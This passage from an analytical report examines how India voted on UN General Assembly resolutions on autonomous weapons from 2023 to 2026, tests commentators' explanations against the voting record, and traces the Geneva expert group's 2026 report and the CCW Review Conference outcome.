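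The United States had voted for both earlier resolutions, and Israel had abstained on them. In 2025 both moved against the resolution, while India moved towards it. India was one of eight states that abstained in the 2024 plenary but neither abstained nor voted against in 2025, along with Estonia, Fiji, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Syria and Ukraine. Some of the others may have been absent in 2025, but the list suggests that several hesitant governments, not only India, found the shorter, Geneva-centred text easier to accept.

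### 2026: a total without India's vote

In operative paragraph 4 of resolution 80/57, the Assembly put autonomous weapons on its agenda for 2026. By 30 October 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had published *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The headline very probably refers to the 2026 vote in the First Committee, because 163 matches none of the six committee and plenary results from 2023 to 2025, and the plenary had never voted on these resolutions before December.

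On 2 November the committee approved a separate draft on regional and subregional arms control by 180 votes to 2, with India and Israel against, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). India thus still objected to regional approaches after the change to PP4. That vote does not show how India voted on autonomous weapons.

A total of 163 may or may not include India. As of early December 2026, India's vote, any explanation it gave and any plenary result remain unconfirmed. India's 2025 vote is a poor guide to its 2026 vote, since it had voted differently in each of the first three years. Any plenary vote in December would also follow the CCW's November conference. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) reports that states at the conference made no firm commitment to rein in the weapons.

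### India's votes by year

| Year and resolution | Vote on the whole | Human rights law paragraph | Stability paragraph | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 78/241 | Against in committee and plenary | Against (PP1) | Against (PP4) | CCW is the right forum; definitions needed; scope too broad; no agreement on regional stability; duplication |
| 2024, 79/62 | Abstained in committee and plenary | Against (PP2) | Against (PP4) | CCW is the right forum; definitions needed; contentious concepts; duplication; human rights and criminal law outside the committee's remit |
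| 2025, 80/57 | For in committee; probably for in plenary | Abstained (PP2) | Probably for (PP4); no state voted against | Sponsors tried to meet its concerns; CCW is still the right forum; human rights law outside the committee's remit |
| 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

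## How commentators explain India's votes, and how well the record supports them

Commentary on India's votes began within a day of the first plenary vote in December 2023. Much of it predates India's first vote in favour, in November 2025, so it explains India's reluctance better than its change of position.

### Investment in military AI

In *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023), a report carried by Arab News, the Japanese agency Jiji Press described all four states that had voted against the resolution (Russia, India, Belarus and Mali) as "actively looking to use AI for military purposes". On 3 January 2024, Human Rights Watch wrote in *Killer Robots* (2024) that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, which had each opposed the resolution or abstained, were investing heavily in military AI. In December 2024, after the second vote, it wrote that "many"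 of the opponents and abstainers were investing heavily, without naming them.

Neither Jiji nor Human Rights Watch says outright that investment caused the votes, though readers could easily infer it. That inference would be weak, because neither source looks at the states that voted in favour. The United States and South Korea also invest heavily in military AI, and both supported the first resolution. Mali voted against it and Fiji abstained in 2024, though neither is a leading developer of military AI.

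India's investment in military AI also explains little about why its vote changed in 2025. The investment is consistent with India's votes in 2023 and 2024, but it could explain the 2025 vote only if India had lost interest in military AI, and no commentator suggests that. A proper test would need spending figures for states on all sides of the vote, or a statement from an Indian official linking a particular programme to a vote.

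### Rivalry with China and Pakistan

MP-IDSA, which India's defence ministry funds, offers a fuller strategic argument, written before the expert group finished its work in September 2026 and possibly before the 2025 vote. It argues that India must not fall behind or accept rules that favour more advanced states, because China is building "intelligentised" forces with autonomy in their weapons and Pakistan has nuclear arms. MP-IDSA bases this on the Indian military's general enthusiasm for autonomous systems and does not name a weapon that India would lose under a treaty.

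MP-IDSA also appeals to precedent. India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty because it considered them discriminatory, and it stayed out of the mine ban because of its border with Pakistan. But it joined the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. MP-IDSA suggests it may have done so because their bans are universal and verified, though only the chemical weapons convention has a verification system.

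The mine ban is a closer parallel to a treaty on autonomous weapons than the Non-Proliferation Treaty is. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other parties, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would presumably set the same rules for everyone. India's difficulty with the mine ban is that China and Pakistan have not joined it either. By that logic, whether India joined a treaty on autonomous weapons would depend on whether its neighbours joined and whether India could check that they complied, which is hard when the autonomy is in software.

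India also has a strategic reason to care how a ban defines autonomous weapons, apart from any wish to delay. MP-IDSA lists both China and Pakistan among the states that favour a complete ban. But China has defined the weapons so narrowly that a ban on its terms would probably restrict it very little, while a broader ban could cover weapons that India wants.

The argument explains resistance to a treaty better than resistance to a General Assembly resolution, which did not ban any weapons. It fits the vote against in 2023 if India saw the first resolution as a step towards a treaty. It fits 2024 less well, because the Assembly moved closer to treaty talks that year and India softened its vote. The 2025 vote in favour is compatible with it, since the resolution still did not restrict what India could develop. But the rivalry had not eased by then, as India and Pakistan had fought a brief conflict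 six months earlier, in May 2025.

The clearest sign of the rivalry in the voting record is India's opposition to the paragraphs on regional stability, a phrase the sponsors removed in 2025. If India read the phrase as a reference to the balance with Pakistan, the strategic argument could help explain both its earlier opposition and the later change in its vote. India has not said that it did, and none of its three explanations of vote on these resolutions mentions China or Pakistan.

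### Voluntary commitments and the Geneva forum

MP-IDSA describes India as a champion of "flexible, voluntary commitments" and wants it to press for a political declaration based on the eleven guiding principles. If this preference alone decided India's votes, India would have voted in favour every year, because all three resolutions were non-binding. India also does not welcome every voluntary initiative. At a UN session in Geneva in 2026, according to NDTV, an Indian representative named Singh warned about the growing number of parallel tracks, meaning the talks on autonomous weapons and initiatives by smaller groups of states. The forum seems to matter more to India than whether the rules are voluntary.

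MP-IDSA also says that India has repeatedly urged states not to create other frameworks for discussing these weapons. India gives the same explanation. It best fits the 2025 vote, when the Assembly directed the work back to Geneva and India voted in favour. It only partly fits the 2023 vote, since the Assembly had named the expert group as the main channel for action. It does not fit the 2024 vote, when India softened its position even though the Assembly was setting up talks in New York.

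India's statements in Geneva do not help explain that move. In both years, India spoke at the annual meeting of the CCW's parties, between the committee vote and the plenary vote. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *Statement by India at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2023) and its 2024 counterpart have almost identical opening passages, although India's vote had changed.

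Those statements do show that India's attachment to the CCW involves more than a veto. India belongs to all five of its protocols, so it has accepted binding rules made there. Bhatt and Bharadwaj, writing in August 2024, between the first and second resolutions, also stress that India has been active in the expert group, though they acknowledge criticism that the group is slow. An account of what India did about the New York consultations of May 2025 is missing. If India attended and found them harmless, its fear of a rival process may have faded.

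### The new text and the company India kept

*India's Explanation of Vote* (2025), by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, attributes India's vote to changes the sponsors made to the text. The edits to the 2025 draft support this explanation, but they cannot explain India's abstention in 2024, when the text had moved further from its position. Austria or another sponsor could settle much of the question by saying what India asked for and whether it promised its vote in return.

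India may also have abstained in 2024 to avoid voting with Russia and Belarus. None of these commentators suggests this, but the timing fits. In the 2023 plenary, only Russia, Belarus and Mali voted with India, and in 2024 both India and Mali stopped voting with Russia and Belarus.

India's later votes count against the idea that embarrassment at siding with Russia explains its 2024 vote. Abstaining was enough to separate India from Russia, yet in 2025 India voted in favour. By then the United States and Israel were also voting against, so opposition had become less isolating. India also accepts isolation when it considers an issue important enough. It was the only state to oppose the 2023 draft on regional arms control, and in November 2026 only Israel joined it in opposing that year's draft. The New Indian Express reported that Pakistan and Belarus had proposed the 2026 draft, which may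 have made it easier for India to oppose. Embarrassment could still have played some part in 2024, but only a diplomat's account or internal papers could show it.

### Does the Geneva group cover "the full range"?

In its 2025 explanation of vote, India said that the expert group was comprehensively and inclusively addressing "the full range of challenges and concerns". If that were true, the Assembly would have little to add.

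Human Rights Watch had disputed this a year earlier, in December 2024, when it listed subjects it thought earlier discussions had overlooked, including ethics, human rights law, proliferation, and the effects on global security and regional stability. India had objected to the Assembly's treatment of two of these, human rights law and regional stability, so India's "full range" is narrower than the campaigners'.

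The group's final session, which began on 31 August 2026, tested the claim. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), a machine-made transcript of the opening, records the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, telling delegations that they had the room for only thirty more hours. Delegations adopted a report by consensus early on 5 September.

The report contains the first agreed description of the weapons, which the chair called a working characterisation. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its primary function or what its designers intended. It covers a system that chooses its own targets within a class set by its operators. The chair distinguished this from a case where the operators themselves have picked a specific group, such as a particular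 military formation.

India had wanted to exclude weapons that keep a human in or on the loop. A test based on capability could cover some of those, if they can also operate without the human, so India may have given ground, but it still welcomed the characterisation. Delegations agreed on the characterisation ten months after India voted in favour, so it cannot have caused that vote. It met, at least provisionally, the demand for definitions that India had made in 2023 and 2024.

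The chair summarized the rest of the report at a preparatory meeting the following week, as recorded in the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report affirms that humanitarian law applies, requires control and human judgment, and sets out measures to reduce risks and ensure accountability. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work.

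Human Rights Watch welcomed parts of the report but listed what delegations had taken out during the final session:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
- international law other than humanitarian law
- ethical considerations
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

It blamed "certain states", including Russia and the United States, and did not mention India. Austria's delegate also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

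India's claim is better supported by what the group discussed than by what it agreed. Delegations had evidently considered ethics and the design of weapons, since both were in the draft, but these were removed as delegations sought consensus. The group is also "inclusive" only in a limited sense. Observers, the Red Cross and campaigners took part, but only the CCW's 128 parties decide, and about a third of the UN's members are not parties.

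### What India said before the Review Conference, and what the conference agreed

Support for negotiating on the basis of the group's text had grown quickly since 42 states backed it in September 2025. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states, 66 of them parties to the CCW. After the final session, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties, a majority of the convention's members. More states wanted a treaty in principle, but their number had changed less. Human Rights Watch already counted more than 100 in January 2024.

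At the preparatory meeting in September, India's ambassador called the characterisation and the agreed elements "an important accomplishment" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, 2026, transcript of the first day). She or he described the elements as "built around the two-tier approach", under which states would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the others. The ambassador again called the CCW the appropriate forum, noted that states face "differing security realities", and asked that talks on an instrument find common ground without "fragmentation of the normative sphere".

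India thus welcomed a structure that includes prohibitions, which goes beyond the voluntary declaration MP-IDSA recommends. It did not say whether the prohibitions should be legally binding and, unlike Brazil, Austria and others, it did not ask the conference to open negotiations. But it also did not raise objections such as those of Türkiye, which said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument, or Russia, which saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

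The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) cites Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, as saying that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure because Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights. The delegates worked informally all week.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Rauf added that Russia had insisted on removing the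 phrase "prohibitions and restrictions".

The new mandate still goes modestly further than the 2023 one, which asked only for elements of an instrument. The instrument's legal form remains open, which suits India's position. India cannot have blocked the mandate, since the parties adopted it by consensus, but it is unclear what India said in the November talks. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules and around 100 countries as supporters. It does not mention India.

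### Does consensus protect the rules or prevent them?

Critics of the CCW see that outcome as typical. Varella (2024), in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW*, described "minority rule" in the expert group and thought the group could not be further from a meaningful agreement. The September 2026 report proved that too pessimistic, although the deletions from it support the complaint about minority rule. At the preparatory meeting, Panama's delegate said that states were using consensus as a veto.

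Human Rights Watch blamed India, among others, for the deadlock of 2021. In December 2024 it again named India among the states that had exploited the consensus rule to block proposals for a treaty. India's earlier statements fit this charge, but the evidence for 2026 is weaker. Civilsdaily, an Indian exam-preparation site, reported in September that Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, had named India among the opponents. That report is second-hand, and India's public statement that month was conciliatory.

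Defenders of consensus reply that rules made without the main military powers would not bind them. The United States told the preparatory meeting that the CCW has "all of the key countries", and Japan argued that rules backed by consensus would be more effective. MP-IDSA expects a treaty adopted through a General Assembly vote to have limited effect, because the main users of a weapon usually stay out of such treaties. It also fears that India would lose its influence over the rules.

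India's record supports this reply. It has joined every CCW protocol but not the mine ban or the cluster munitions treaty, which other states negotiated outside the convention. A treaty without the main powers can also put pressure on the states that join it. In a March 2026 report for Reuters, Le Poidevin mentioned that European states had recently withdrawn from the mine ban because of threats from Russia, which is not a party.

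Yet states can still decline to join a protocol adopted by consensus. Cuba told the preparatory meeting that it remains committed to the original mines protocol and will not be pushed into the amended one. A treaty may also influence states outside it. India has not joined the mine ban, but it attends the ban's meetings as an observer and maintains a moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines, though the ban may not have caused the moratorium.

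India may have to choose between the two routes in 2028. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Geneva talks failed. Rauf expects the same pressure if the new mandate produces nothing, and compares it with the Oslo Process, the separate talks that led to the ban on cluster munitions. India would then have to decide whether to join negotiations it could not block.
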